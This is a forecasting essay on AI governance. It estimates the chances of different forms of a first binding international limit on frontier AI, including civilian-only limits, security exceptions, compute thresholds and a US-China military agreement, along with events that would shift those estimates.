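The percentages below are rough judgements about the first binding limit on frontier AI, assuming governments agree on one by the end of 2036, which they may well not do. The latest American step, an agreement that President Trump had technology executives sign in September 2026, was mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

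| First binding limit | Chance now | Event that would raise it | Chance after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI only | 50% | The UN resolution that opens negotiations restricts them to the "non-military domain" | 70% |
| General limit with a conditional security exception | 20% | A draft with broad government support names a body to review security claims | 35% |
| Limit on training, whoever the user is | 15% | The United States or China declares its military AI computing capacity to the other | 40% |
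| Separate agreement between major military powers | 15% | American and Chinese defence officials start regular talks on accidents with frontier models | 30% |

**A civilian-only limit** is the easiest to negotiate. The UN already has civilian forums for AI, most binding AI laws have similar exclusions, and militaries would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors. Governments that care about frontier risk might accept the exclusion because they would rather have a partial agreement soon than hold out for a complete one and get nothing.

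The effect of such a limit would depend on what negotiators excluded. They could exclude every model built for an army, as South Korea's law appears to do, or they could cover companies regardless of who their customers are, as California does. The Californian approach would exclude only laboratories run by governments, so it would cover most of the risk as long as companies train nearly all the leading models.

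Either version would also have to cover models that nobody sells. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's published figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of its best public one. A limit that applied only at the point of sale would have missed all three.

Guterres asked for a framework within a year, so the resolution to watch could appear during 2027. Its early drafts would be worth reading too, because diplomats added the words about the non-military domain to the panel's terms of reference in stages. If negotiators considered that wording for the resolution and removed it, the chance of a civilian-only limit should fall to perhaps 35%.

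**A general limit with a conditional security exception** would cover defence laboratories but include a restriction clause. A government that showed the need might, for instance, replace international inspectors with its own security-cleared ones or keep test results secret.

Negotiators could borrow from the restriction clauses that the Convention's drafters considered and from California's rules on secrets. The practical obstacle is finding people with security clearances who can review a frontier model. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative from August 2026, offers training and tools to public bodies that oversee intelligence and security work. Some of those bodies could eventually review frontier models, but they might hesitate to accept training from a company whose models they would have to assess.

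The exception must not apply to the ceiling itself, because a government would most want to exceed the ceiling when it believed a rival was about to do so, which is when the ceiling would be most needed. European governments have already rejected a weaker version of this arrangement for intelligence services, so 20% may be too high. Where a draft puts its security wording would be an early sign. The wording is likely to be an exclusion if it appears in the article on scope, but a separate article on exceptions would suggest that negotiators were at least considering conditions.

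A limit on training that applied regardless of who uses the model would avoid arguments about purpose. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity do not need to know whether a model will translate intercepted messages or recommend films. The Montreal Protocol limits halon production in much the same way.

This approach has become harder as training has become more efficient. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. The safety duties in California and South Korea start at about 10^26 operations, so an international limit set at that level would miss many of the most capable models. Ten thousand advanced chips could reach it in about four months, and a government could hide a site of that size much more easily than a giant commercial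 data centre.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but inspectors would have to visit many more buildings, some of them on military bases. Governments would also have to give up the protection for research that they defended in Strasbourg. If the United States and China exchanged figures on their military computing, that would be strong evidence that they were willing to do this, because neither has an obvious reason to reveal such figures unless it expects something in return.

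**A separate agreement between major military powers** would cover only the AI that those states build and use, leaving civilian companies to other rules. It would need few signatures, and it would include the United States and China, the two governments with the most to fear from each other's AI laboratories. Their joint statement of November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is a weak precedent.

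A useful agreement would probably start with a modest duty, such as warning the other side when a state laboratory loses control of a model, much as the 1986 convention requires for nuclear accidents. Regular talks between defence officials would show that both sides took the danger seriously, but talks demand little of either side, so they would raise the estimate only to 30%.

Such an agreement could also exist alongside a civilian-only limit, and together they would cover more than either alone. Gaps would remain, because the two powers could omit whatever they considered too valuable to limit, and neither arrangement would cover other countries' defence laboratories.

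A serious accident at a military laboratory would probably change the forecast more than any of the diplomatic events in the table. It would make the danger concrete for governments that now consider it speculative, and a new exclusion for such laboratories would be hard to defend. But other governments would first have to learn about the accident, and no existing agreement would require the laboratory's government to tell them.
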